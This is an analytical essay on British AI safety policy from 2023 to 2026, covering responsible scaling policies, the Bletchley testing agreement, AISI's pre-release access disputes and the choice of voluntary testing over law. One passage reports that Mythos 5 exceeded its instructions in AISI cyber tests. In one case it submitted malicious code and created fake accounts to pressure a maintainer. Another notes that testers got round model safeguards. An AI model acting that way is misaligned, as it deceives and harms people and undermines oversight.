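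The framework suited people who disagreed about the danger, because those who expected catastrophe could expect the tests to halt development, while those who thought the fear exaggerated could expect the tests to find no danger. However, it relied heavily on the tests, and ARC Evals admitted that the science behind them was very new. ARC Evals also suggested an exception for a cautious developer whose reckless rivals were racing ahead, which could continue if it told the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

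Anthropic adopted the first of these policies on 19 September 2023, a week before ARC Evals published its explanation. Anthropic (2023) created a series of "AI Safety Levels" modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories, and placed its current model, Claude 2, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or achieved a 50 per cent success rate on a set of tasks that tested for early signs of self-replication. Anthropic promised to pause training before a model's abilities outstripped the security measures in place.

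When Anthropic announced its safety policy, it credited ARC Evals with "originating and spearheading" the policy's framework. The policy also refers to emerging government proposals in Britain, the EU and the United States, so officials may have had some influence too.

How the idea reached government is less clear. By 26 September Donelan had discussed responsible scaling in a speech, which ARC Evals cited in a footnote about the parties it had been consulting. She could have heard about it from Christiano or ARC Evals, who were both working with the Taskforce, or from Anthropic, which she had met three weeks before it published its policy. Very likely she heard about it from Anthropic and at least one of the other two.

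In September Donelan also asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. They responded on nine areas of safety that the government had proposed, according to LBC's *ChatGPT maker among AI firms to publish safety policies in transparency push* (2023). The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* listed six companies that had published theirs by 27 October: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. The chair's summary later added Inflection.

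On the same day, the government published its own paper on emerging safety processes. It included "responsible capability scaling", under which companies would decide in advance which risks to monitor, whom to notify, and what level of dangerous ability would make them slow down or pause. Ministers noted that several companies were already doing this. Dario Amodei spoke about Anthropic's policy at a Bletchley roundtable on the subject.

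A safety nonprofit's idea thus became government guidance within about six weeks of Anthropic adopting it. The advocates clearly influenced policy here, but Anthropic's example must have helped, because officials could recommend something a leading developer had already accepted.

ARC Evals wrote that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend scaling policies as a substitute for regulation. It had revised the passage on 26 October, after readers worried that people would take it to mean the opposite. The government's paper, published a day later, was however only a "point of reference" and did not bind companies. Companies could therefore set their own limits, and no official could penalise them for ignoring or changing them. Several participants at Bletchley said that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis.

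Safety researchers were also divided over the idea. *Responsible Scaling Policies* (elifland, 2023), an index on an alignment research forum, includes one post titled "RSPs are pauses done right" and another calling them "Risk Management Done Wrong". Advocates who wanted an immediate pause had reason to fear that a promise to stop later would replace it.

### How outside researchers scored the policies

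Researchers led by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge research centre, used expert judgment to score the companies' published policies against the government's 42 main recommendations. Anthropic did best on responsible scaling.

The result is a little circular, because the government had drawn its section on scaling partly from practices that companies already followed, and Anthropic had published the first policy of this kind. A high score shows that Anthropic's policy matched the government's idea of a good one, not that the policy would prevent a catastrophe.

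Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024) made a later, more demanding comparison in *Responsible Scaling*, examining Anthropic's policy against the detailed practices on scaling in the government paper. They praised the company's promise to pause and thought others should copy it, but they criticised the company's thresholds, its arrangements for telling governments about danger, and its plans for outside checks.

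Anderson-Samways and colleagues criticised the thresholds by comparing them with the risks tolerated in other industries. Regulators and industry bodies set the maximum tolerable risk of an accident that kills at least 1,000 people at between about one in 10,000 and one in 10 billion per year. Anthropic had tentatively suggested that a model would reach level 4 when the risk of its misuse in a field equalled the existing risk without AI. For a biological catastrophe, Anderson-Samways and colleagues put that existing risk at perhaps one in 100 per year, a hundred times the highest of those limits. They acknowledged that the estimate was uncertain, which was another reason to prefer a fixed limit.

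Anderson-Samways and colleagues also found that Anthropic had not promised to alert the authorities when a model crossed a threshold. Its policy mentioned consulting governments only if a reckless rival threatened an imminent global catastrophe. They wanted outsiders to verify the company's test results at level 3, whereas Anthropic planned this at level 4. The interests of companies and advocates are likely to diverge on these points, because early reporting and outside checks give other people grounds to interfere with a release.

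Such policies have since become common among frontier developers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July 2026, and the company still describes it as voluntary. When AISI helped organise a conference on company safety frameworks, DSIT wrote that it was mainly intended for staff at the companies that had signed up to the government's safety commitments.

### Yoshua Bengio's scientific report

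The safety advocates' other clear gain from the summit was the choice of Yoshua Bengio to lead an international report on the science of AI safety. Sunak had proposed the report a week earlier. In the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he compared it to the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and announced that Bengio would chair it. Bengio had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and signed the extinction statement in May.

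Clifford told MPs that the government wanted Bengio because he saw the urgency and could commit to finishing a report before the next summit, which was only six months away. Mian added that officials had got to know him through the Taskforce's advisory board. His seat on the board had therefore led to a much more prominent international role.

The arrangement limited the companies' involvement. Each of the 28 countries would nominate an expert, and the organisers asked them not to choose people with large commercial interests. That request would have made LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio but doubted the danger, an awkward choice while he worked for Meta. Bengio had to work with a diverse group of academics and take advice from the countries' nominees, rather than simply write up his own opinions. The report was to summarise existing research without recommending policies.

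No published account shows a company lobbying for or against him. His scientific standing would have made him an obvious candidate anyway, but the government might have chosen someone less worried about extreme risks if it had not already spent months with people who shared his concern.

### Requests for records of the planning

According to Byline Times, The Citizens also tried unsuccessfully to find out from the department what part technology companies were playing in planning the summit. Labour had a similar complaint. PoliticsHome's *Labour "Left In The Dark" On Global AI Safety Summit* reported the week before the event that the party's technology spokesperson, Alex Davies-Jones, had accused ministers of keeping Labour "in the dark".

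Later freedom of information requests produced more, but on other subjects. The Scottish Government's *Correspondence relating to the UK Government's AI safety summit* covers its exchanges with British ministers and officials, with some official advice and drafts withheld. In 2024 someone asked DSIT for Clifford's declarations of interest, describing him as a shareholder in the AI company Faculty, which was on the summit's guest list. The department released only part of what it held.

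The government has described its contacts with companies in general terms. It told Parliament that it had gathered views from hundreds of British stakeholders and encouraged frontier developers to publish their safety policies. The companies' comments on drafts of the objectives and programme, if they made any, would best show whether DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic asked for the focus on frontier risks or merely accepted it.

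## The November 2023 testing agreement and whether companies kept to it

Whether the companies later broke a promise to Britain depends largely on what they agreed at Bletchley Park on 2 November 2023, in Sunak's session with a small group of governments and developers. The UK government published a "Chair's Statement of Session Outcomes" that day, giving its account, as host, of what the participants agreed. The statement is separate from the Bletchley Declaration, which the 28 countries at the summit had agreed the day before without the companies.

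### What the participants agreed

The participants agreed that it was important to work together to test the next generation of AI models for risks to national security, safety and society. They acknowledged that new models needed rigorous assessment before and after deployment, but did not settle who would do it. Developers accepted a responsibility to design and run safety tests. Governments accepted an "increasing role" in seeing that outsiders also tested the models. Governments also planned to invest in their own testing capacity, work towards shared methods, and pass results to other countries where a model would be used, if they could do so safely.

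Nothing in the statement commits a company to giving AISI a model, and the word "access" does not appear in it. The statement mentions AISI only as Britain's own contribution, tasked with building its evaluation process in time for the next generation of models.

The statement also makes each government responsible for the external testing of models "developed within their countries", cooperating with other governments "as appropriate". For OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, that meant the American government. Britain's strongest claim was to test Google DeepMind's models, though that company's parent is American. The participants added that any government could still protect its citizens from models deployed in its territory. This gave Britain a reason to test American models, but it didn't entitle Britain to access them. Under the agreement as written, Britain might have received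 only the results of American tests.

The statement names ten companies because it lists Google and Google DeepMind separately, but Matt Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee six days later that nine had signed up. The governments were those of the G7 countries, Australia, Singapore and South Korea, plus the European Union.

### What Sunak and Clifford said about it

In his closing speech, which the UK government published the same day, Sunak described a firmer agreement than the one in the participants' published statement. He announced a "landmark agreement" to "work together on testing the safety of new AI models before they are released", which was a fair summary of the shared aim. But he also welcomed the companies' agreement "to deepen the privileged access that the UK has to their models", which is not in the statement. He expected AISI to be ready to assess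 the next models before their deployment in 2024, whereas the participants had mentioned assessing models due for deployment that year without saying that the assessment would come first.

The UK government worded its press release more cautiously. It reported agreement that governments had a role in seeing that external testing took place, so that companies would no longer be solely responsible for determining whether their models were safe.

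Clifford went further than Sunak. When Dawn Butler asked whether the developers had agreed to provide full access, he said the statement would show that "they agree to provide access consistent with pre-deployment testing". The statement contains no such agreement. The committee's chair, Greg Clark, later asked whether all the developers had signed up to give access to their models, and Clifford said all nine had.

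In the same session he conceded that the agreement was "not a law" and that in theory the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". He believed they were entering into it in good faith, and he saw the next two summits, six and twelve months away, as checkpoints at which governments could ask how well the testing had gone.

Both men may have been describing something real but unpublished. Officials were still negotiating the detailed agreements that followed from the June promise. Clifford called these agreements "hugely complex" because they raised commercial, security and intellectual property questions. The companies may also have agreed to more in the closed session than they did in writing.

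### Whether there was a promise to break

The argument that no company had clearly committed itself rests on gaps in the two promises. The June promise covered only three companies and did not clearly include access before release. The November statement covered more companies and mentioned assessment before deployment, but it did not assign that assessment to AISI or require anyone to hand over a model. A company could therefore release a model without showing it to AISI and still comply with the wording of both.

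Clifford, who had represented the Prime Minister at the summit, told Parliament that the companies had agreed to pre-release access. The companies benefited from looking more accountable than the agreement's text made them, so it would be self-serving for them to fall back on that text later. A spoken understanding can also be a promise, but nobody published which models this one covered, how long the testers would have, or what would happen after a bad result.

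The defence is strongest for companies such as Meta and Microsoft, which had made no promise in June. It is weaker for OpenAI and Anthropic, which had made one and knew how the Prime Minister was describing their cooperation.

### The disputed launches of early 2024

The table lists the launches that matter most to the argument. It is not a full list of AISI's tests.

| Launch | Model | Did AISI have it before release? |
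|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Google's Gemini Ultra | Yes |
| March 2024 | Anthropic's Claude 3 | Reportedly not |
| June 2024 | Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes |
| December 2024 | OpenAI's o1 | Yes |
| April 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | At about the time of its limited launch |
| 1 September 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 | Reportedly not |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Yes |
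| 22 September 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Reportedly not |

By February 2024 the companies were pressing AISI to explain which tests it was running, how long they would take and how it would deal with any risks it found, the *Financial Times* reported. The government replied that it would share its findings with developers and expected them to act on any risks before launch, but it had no power to make them do so.

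The questions were reasonable. AISI was three months old, and Emran Mian had told MPs in November that he would not call it fully operational. An open-ended test could also disrupt a company's launch schedule. But the companies could have raised these questions before Sunak announced an agreement, and the lack of answers gave any reluctant company an excuse to wait.

In April 2024, Politico reported that OpenAI and Meta had not given AISI pre-release access to the models they were about to launch. Anthropic had released Claude 3 in March without giving AISI pre-release access. Of the four companies, only Google DeepMind, which is based in London, had given AISI this access.

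Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that testing before deployment was a nice idea but very difficult to implement, and that Anthropic was working with AISI on how to do it. Clark had co-written the proposal for government monitoring of AI that officials cited in the white paper, so his explanation is easier to believe than it would be from an opponent of government involvement. It doesn't explain why Google DeepMind had managed such testing, though being in the same city as the testers may have helped.

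Meta's Nick Clegg gave a different reason. He said that companies could not jump through hoops in every country, and that Meta's main relationship was with the American AI Safety Institute. He wanted to see how the British and American institutes would work together first. Politico also reported that people inside the companies feared setting a precedent that other governments would want to follow, the same objection they had raised to sharing model weights.

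Clegg's position is closer than Sunak's speech to the November text, in which the participants gave the leading role to the government of the country where a model was developed. It is less convincing as a safety policy, particularly for Meta. Because Meta published the weights of its Llama models, testing before release matters more for them than for models that OpenAI or Anthropic can still change or withdraw. Clegg's condition was also close to being met, since the two governments had signed a joint testing agreement at the start of that month.

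The Seoul summit in May was the first of Clifford's checkpoints. Only one of the three companies that had promised access in June 2023 had clearly given it before a release, judging by the evidence from April.

### Gemini Ultra, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The record improved that summer, when Anthropic gave AISI Claude 3.5 Sonnet before launching it in June. AISI tested the American model and shared its results with the American institute, which reversed the division of labour in the November statement. In the autumn the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of the same model and then OpenAI's o1.

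Their joint reports also show the limits of the arrangement. The testers found they could routinely get round the safeguards in the version of Claude they received, and published this about four weeks after that model's launch. They published their results on o1 about two weeks after its launch. The developers would have had findings sooner, but the public could not use the reports to judge whether the models should be launched.

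According to TIME, AISI tested 16 models in its first year, at least three of them before release: Gemini Ultra, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. People with knowledge of the Gemini test told the magazine that it had found no significant new risks. The total of 16 is weak evidence of whether companies kept to the agreement, because AISI could test models that were already released without any promise from the companies. In May 2024, for example, it published results for five publicly available models under code names.

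Three known pre-release tests were far fewer than Sunak's speech had led people to expect, though more than the November statement required.

### Claude Mythos and the summer of 2026

By 2026, pre-release access had become normal enough that its absence made news. In April, AISI published its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic considered Mythos too powerful for general release and restricted it to approved partners in Project Glasswing, an industry group it had formed around the model.

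AISI tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says it was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version, tested in May, finished it in six of ten. The newer version also completed AISI's other simulated network in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before.

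Tests like these serve the government's purpose, because officials learn early how much help a model could give an attacker. They also do Anthropic little harm. A finding that its model is the best in the world at breaking into networks is alarming, but it is useful publicity because Anthropic sells that model to people who defend networks.

Then, on 12 June, the American government banned non-US nationals from using Anthropic's next models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the ban covered foreign employees of American companies and cyber defenders in partner countries. Anthropic suspended access to both models. The government lifted the ban less than three weeks later, but it had shown that it could cut off foreign users, presumably including British officials, whatever a company had promised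 them.

AISI was able to test Mythos 5. In July it discovered that models had acted against real people during its cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond its instructions in nine of 43 evaluation runs. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, according to the AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The incident caused no real-world harm. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, which it no longer does, so its report of 4 August embarrassed the testers as well as Anthropic.

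### Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Fable was available to everyone, while Mythos went only to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The *Financial Times* then revealed that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1 for testing before its release, although comparable American organisations had.

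The Next Web repeats the newspaper's claim that this was the first time anyone had withheld a major model from AISI before launch. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* makes the same claim about Anthropic's models alone. Both claims conflict with April 2024 reports that Anthropic had released Claude 3 without pre-release testing by AISI. Mythos 5.1 may have been the first such case since pre-release access became routine.

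AISI's loss was significant even though it could still use Fable 5.1 like any other customer. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which launched the next versions, explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, which would stop a tester from seeing much of what the model could do. Testing Fable was enough to meet Clifford's minimum standard of 2023, that models be tested in the form the public would use, but AISI needed Mythos to measure dangerous abilities properly.

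### Explanations for the decision

Anthropic has not explained the decision directly, and it declined to comment to Politico. It came closest in its launch announcement, where it wrote that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to widen access, including to international partners (quoted in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic presented the restriction there as temporary and linked it to the U.S. government, but did not say that the government had imposed it.

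On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the American government had tested them. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg. A senior American official told Politico that the request was made "because they're American companies", and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model. The stated aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models.

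The request also affected other launches. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that AISI would not get to test Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna, which Anthropic and OpenAI had launched on 22 September.

There is some doubt about Mythos 5.1, because Politico's story appeared more than three weeks after the launch and Stan writes only that Anthropic "appears to have agreed so far". But there were earlier signs of American control. In August CNBC reported that the companies needed government approval for the partners who received their restricted models, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The White House called their participation "voluntary", but CNBC's sources disagreed.

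At about the same time, AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release. This does not necessarily contradict the White House explanation, because the request was to wait for an American review, and OpenAI could have given AISI the model once that review was over.

Other explanations are less convincing. Anthropic might have resented AISI's report on the July incident, which ITPro and The Next Web both mention without connecting it to the decision. Yet in October the company and AISI published separate analyses of the incident on the same day, which they would have been unlikely to do if they had fallen out. The lawyer Preston Byrne blamed Britain's regulation of online speech. Both theories are specific to Britain, but ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also had Mythos 5 in September but not Mythos 5.1. A general restriction on foreign users explains this better.

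British officials feared a wider protectionist turn among American AI companies. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called the episode "just the start of what is to come". He argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and that any British strategy relying on AISI for more than two years was "unserious". Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, was more worried about safety. He called the episode a "worrying precedent" and thought AISI had more overall capacity than CAISI, its American counterpart. If he is right, putting the American review first means the institute with more capacity gets a model later or not at all.

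The Cabinet Office avoided criticising Anthropic. Its spokesperson told ITPro that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", and pointed to the test of GPT-6 Astra. But AISI's director, the former No 10 adviser Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it lacked access to the Anthropic model.

The Trump administration appears to have withdrawn the request within weeks. The *Telegraph* reported the withdrawal on 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Developers could again give AISI early access without displeasing the White House. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, described this as a big win for Britain, which was preparing to push for tougher security measures and international regulation. AISI's access now depended on decisions by the US government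 as well as by the companies.

### What the record suggests about the companies' motives

The companies' early record fits poorly with the idea that they offered tests mainly out of concern about their own models. If that had been their main reason, the most worried companies should have been the most reliable, keeping up access when it was inconvenient and caring most about their most dangerous models. Yet Google DeepMind gave AISI a model before release, while Anthropic, which talked about extreme risk at least as much, launched Claude 3 without doing so. The record from June 2024 fits better. Anthropic gave AISI a model it considered too dangerous to sell openly and kept cooperating after AISI published an unflattering report, although no law required it to do either.

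A company trying to head off legislation would instead favour a prominent announcement with few obligations, and would lose interest once the threat of a law had passed. The November agreement fits that description. The timing in early 2024 is also suggestive. In February the government confirmed that it planned no immediate AI law, and by April most of the leading developers had still not given pre-release access. But access then grew, even though the government had ruled out an early law. Companies may have been looking ahead to a Labour government, since Labour was likely to win the coming election and was promising binding rules. They also had laws in the EU and the United States to consider, so British politics alone cannot test this explanation.

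Government pressure best explains why access varied between companies and over time, if pressure is judged by which government could do a company the most harm. Google DeepMind had the most at stake in Britain, and it went first. Clegg openly ranked the American institute above the British one. In 2026 Anthropic, which had been subject to an American ban on foreign users in June, apparently did what the White House asked in September. Sunak had no comparable threat to make in 2023. He could offer the companies prestige, expertise and a friendly relationship, and under this mild pressure they behaved quite differently from one another. Their own attitudes and practical difficulties must have mattered more then.

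The Mythos 5.1 episode is weaker evidence about Anthropic's sincerity than the headlines implied, because a company can want outside testing and still give way to a government that has recently shut down its foreign business. The episode does show that a sincere promise was not enough to guarantee access. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, concluded that an institute relying on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that testing should be compulsory. A British law requiring testing would have given Anthropic a reason to refuse the White House, but might also have left it with contradictory orders from two governments.

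Anthropic's next launch, Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, is a better test of its motives because it came four weeks after the reported reversal, when the White House was no longer an obstacle. If AISI received the model before its release, that would support the view that American pressure explains the September decision. If Anthropic again withheld it from AISI without being asked to, its own preferences would look much more important.

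## The choice of voluntary testing over legislation

When Ed Newton-Rex called for compulsory testing in 2026, MPs, peers, safety advocates and even some of the companies had been asking for binding rules on AI since 2023. But testing stayed voluntary under three successive prime ministers. Rishi Sunak argued it was too early for a law. Keir Starmer's party promised one and did not deliver it. Andy Burnham's ministers now say a British law could backfire.

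### The narrow bill of 2023

In its August interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked for a narrow AI bill in that autumn's King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for new laws. The request was especially awkward for Sunak because the MP who chaired the committee, the former cabinet minister Greg Clark, was a Conservative. The speech would be the last before a general election, and Clark later told officials that Parliament would have no other chance to legislate until 2025.

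The bill they had in mind was modest. At the hearing on 8 November 2023, Tracey Crouch, a Conservative member, described it as a way to give regulators guidance and direction. Clark connected it to the "due regard" duty that ministers had considered in the white paper, and to small changes in regulators' powers. Neither suggested it would force a developer to hand over a model for testing. The frontier companies therefore had little reason to oppose the bill, and its absence from the King's Speech is weak evidence that they opposed it.

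Ministers had been building a case for refusing to legislate. In September, Verdict reported that Oliver Dowden would warn the United Nations that AI was developing too fast for legislation to keep up. Sunak gave a fuller explanation on 26 October, in the speech that announced AISI. He said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", called this a point of principle, and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. The UK Government used the same argument in its founding paper for AISI, which says that governments can regulate AI effectively only once they understand it better.

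Sunak used officials' limited understanding of AI models to argue against legislating at all, but it is a good reason to avoid only some laws. A detailed safety threshold written into law without that understanding would probably be wrong. Limited understanding is a much weaker reason not to require access to the models, and even slightly favours requiring it, since testing them is one of the main ways officials could learn.

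### Emran Mian's defence to MPs

The King's Speech on 7 November contained no AI bill. The next day, Emran Mian, a senior official, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the government had not yet seen evidence that regulators lacked the powers they needed. The Information Commissioner was already enforcing data protection law against AI developers and users, and the competition authority was studying foundation models. Ministers would reconsider if regulators reported gaps in their powers.

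Clark tested this by asking which regulator was responsible for stopping deepfakes from disrupting an election. Mian named the Electoral Commission, but could not say whether it had the necessary powers. Clark thought it would be a bizarre coincidence if no regulator's powers needed adjusting for AI. Mian replied that the law was already changing, and pointed to the two-week-old Online Safety Act and to bills before Parliament on digital markets and data protection. Clark answered that this proved his point, since regulators had needed new powers in those areas.

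Clark made the stronger case. Mian was defending a judgment about regulators' powers, but he could not tell MPs whether it held in an obvious case, and he may not have checked. He did concede that the decision was "finely balanced".

Clark also gave an example of a voluntary scheme that had gone badly. The government had created a standard for public bodies to disclose the algorithms they use, but those bodies had published only six reports in more than a year. Ministers could have put far more pressure on public bodies than on OpenAI.

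Mian's argument was weakest for frontier models. He agreed that these were changing fastest and that Britain most needed to be able to assess them before deployment. But no single regulator was responsible for large language models, so existing regulators' powers were no substitute for a law, and voluntary testing filled the gap.

Matt Clifford, giving evidence beside him, rejected the charge of regulatory capture. He said the government was subjecting very large companies to unusual scrutiny and leaving alone the small firms that built products on their models. That is a fair answer to the fear that big companies would use safety rules to shut out competitors, but it does not address the worry that the companies under scrutiny could decide how much of it to accept.

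### The response of February 2024

On 2 February 2024, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee criticised the government's approach as too focused on a narrow view of AI safety, according to SCL, an organisation for technology lawyers. The committee wanted more attention to commercial opportunities and nearer-term risks, and warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture. But it still supported mandatory safety tests, according to IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus*.

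The government published its response to the white paper consultation four days later. It kept the principles non-statutory, offered regulators £10 million to build their skills, and asked the main ones to set out their plans by the end of April. But it conceded that every country would eventually need legislation once it understood the risks better. Ministers would consider binding duties for the most capable general-purpose models if voluntary measures proved inadequate.

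Labour's Matt Rodda told PoliticsHome that ministers were still "missing a plan to introduce legislation" and that Britain lagged far behind the United States and the EU.

Ministers had set a condition for legislating, and that spring's disputes over pre-release access gave them grounds to say it had been met. Sunak called an election in May without changing course. The committee's final report, described in WiredGov's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, endorsed regulation by sector and advised the next government to be ready to legislate if that failed, a softer request than the MPs had made the previous summer.

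### What the companies and advocates asked for

Not all the companies opposed regulation in public, so their lobbying does not easily explain the lack of a law. Several made their clearest statements to American audiences in the spring and summer of 2023. At a Senate hearing on 16 May, Sam Altman proposed an agency to license the most capable models, backed by safety standards and independent audits. Nine days later, Microsoft proposed licensing that included testing by outside experts. As well as offering help, Anthropic recommended in a June comment to an American government agency that outside "red teaming" (attempts to get a model to behave dangerously) be compulsory before release.

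Google was less enthusiastic, and told the same agency that it preferred existing regulators to a new one for AI. Meta's Yann LeCun called regulating AI research and development counterproductive.

The table summarises the main public positions from 2023 and early 2024. A dash means the organisation had no prominent position on that point.

| Organisation | Licensing or a new regulator | Compulsory testing or reporting | Liability for harm |
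|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | For licensing the most capable models | For safety tests and outside audits | For a new framework, with users sharing responsibility |
| Microsoft | For licensing the most capable models | For, as a condition of a licence | — |
| Google DeepMind | Parent company preferred existing regulators | For outside testing, without asking for compulsion | — |
| Anthropic | — | For compulsory outside testing before release | — |
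| Meta | Against rules on research and development (LeCun) | Joined voluntary testing, but resisted separate demands from each country | — |
| Future of Life Institute | For new regulators, and a moratorium if companies would not pause | For outside audits | For |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | For early work on regulating the most advanced models | For, in the civil society statement at Bletchley | For, in the same statement |
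| Centre for the Governance of AI | Its researchers discussed licensing as an option | Published a plan for voluntary reports | The same plan suggested some legal protection for companies that report |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | For a legal duty on existing regulators to follow the white paper's principles | For compulsory reporting by developers of foundation models | For clearer law on who is liable |

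OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic were closer to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience than to the British government on compulsory testing. In July 2023 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, among others, published *Frontier AI Regulation*. The paper proposed safety standards, compulsory reporting to regulators and ways to enforce compliance, possibly including licences.

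Public support of this kind committed companies to little, however. Congress was unlikely to create a licensing agency soon, and a company can praise regulation in general while resisting each rule that would bind it. Altman, for example, threatened to leave Europe over the AI Act eight days after recommending licences to the Senate. Licensing could also help companies that can afford the paperwork, which is one reason supporters of open models distrusted it.

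The advocates disagreed about timing and scope. The Future of Life Institute wanted development to stop while governments caught up. The Centre for the Governance of AI published a plan that started with voluntary reports. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted law for AI in general, including the ordinary systems that decide who gets a job or a loan.

They also lacked an agreed candidate for regulator. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, published after the 2024 election, recommended a narrow, flexible bill on frontier safety that left most technical details out of the main legislation. It opposed making AISI the regulator because the role would threaten AISI's standing as a trusted technical body. The concern was reasonable, since companies may share less with an inspector who can punish them. But keeping AISI out of the role meant that a law would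 need a second institution, with its own scarce and expensive experts.

These organisations did not agree on a single proposal, but most would have accepted a law requiring some reporting and testing of the largest models. Their disagreements therefore do not explain why Britain passed no such law.

### Why the EU passed a law

The same companies also lobbied in Brussels, but the EU still passed a law. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT was released. The proposal put heavy duties on "high-risk" uses of AI in fields such as hiring and policing. By 2022, European lawmakers were debating whether general-purpose models should count as high-risk too.

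OpenAI argued that the EU should not treat general-purpose AI models as high-risk by default. TIME reported in June 2023, citing European Commission documents, that the company had told European officials in a 2022 paper that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. Microsoft and Google had also pressed for lighter duties on the developers of large models. The text the European Parliament approved that June did not treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default, and gave their developers separate, lighter duties.

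OpenAI therefore got much of what it had asked for, though it is hard to separate its influence from that of two far larger companies. But the agreement that negotiators reached in December 2023 still requires developers of the most powerful models, such as OpenAI, to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Weeks earlier, the governments of France, Germany and Italy had argued unsuccessfully for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on these models.

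The most important difference between Britain and the EU was probably that the EU already had a bill. Once the Commission had published it, companies could bargain over its clauses, but stopping it would have meant persuading the European Parliament and most of the member governments to abandon two years of work. Britain had no bill, and a prime minister with a majority decides which bills the UK Parliament spends its time on, so Sunak could prevent an AI law by leaving it out of the King's Speech.

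Britain also had a smaller market than the EU. Few companies would give up the European market to avoid a testing requirement, so a threat to leave Britain would have been more believable than Altman's threat to leave the EU. After Brexit, ministers wanted to show that Britain could regulate more lightly than its neighbours. Clifford told MPs that a potential criticism of the EU's AI Act was that it tried to anticipate everything that might go wrong, even in a two-person firm.

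A company that wanted no AI law in the UK only had to encourage ministers to continue what they were already doing. It could do this in a friendly conversation, which would leave almost no evidence. Lobbying in Brussels, by contrast, changed what the law said and left documents that journalists could obtain.

### Labour's promise of binding regulation

The July 2024 election changed the government's stated preference. Labour had promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", TIME reported. According to the PoliticsHome opinion article *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill*, Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary, had said that Labour would make the voluntary codes statutory and require frontier laboratories to release their safety data.

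Starmer was expected to introduce the bill in his first King's Speech, but the government pulled it at the last minute for undisclosed reasons, according to GZERO Media's *From Sunak to Starmer*. The speech included only a general intention to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. That November, officials were still promising legislation. Hersey (2024) reported in *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* that AISI wanted to work with more companies and that the promised law would make this easier.

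In early 2025 The Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the AI bill again, until at least the summer, in an attempt to please the Trump administration. The American vice-president, JD Vance, had denounced European attempts to regulate AI. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chaired the science committee, said most people had understood the bill to be coming soon. Her committee had asked the science minister, Patrick Vallance, whether criticism from Vance and Elon Musk was the reason for the delay.

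Other decisions from the same months fit this explanation. Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration. Rachovitsa interprets both this refusal and AISI's change of name as alignment with new American priorities. In June 2025 ministers planned a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which delayed legislation by at least another year. The music and publishing industries were already in dispute with technology companies over copyright, so adding it to the bill made a quick law on frontier models much less likely.

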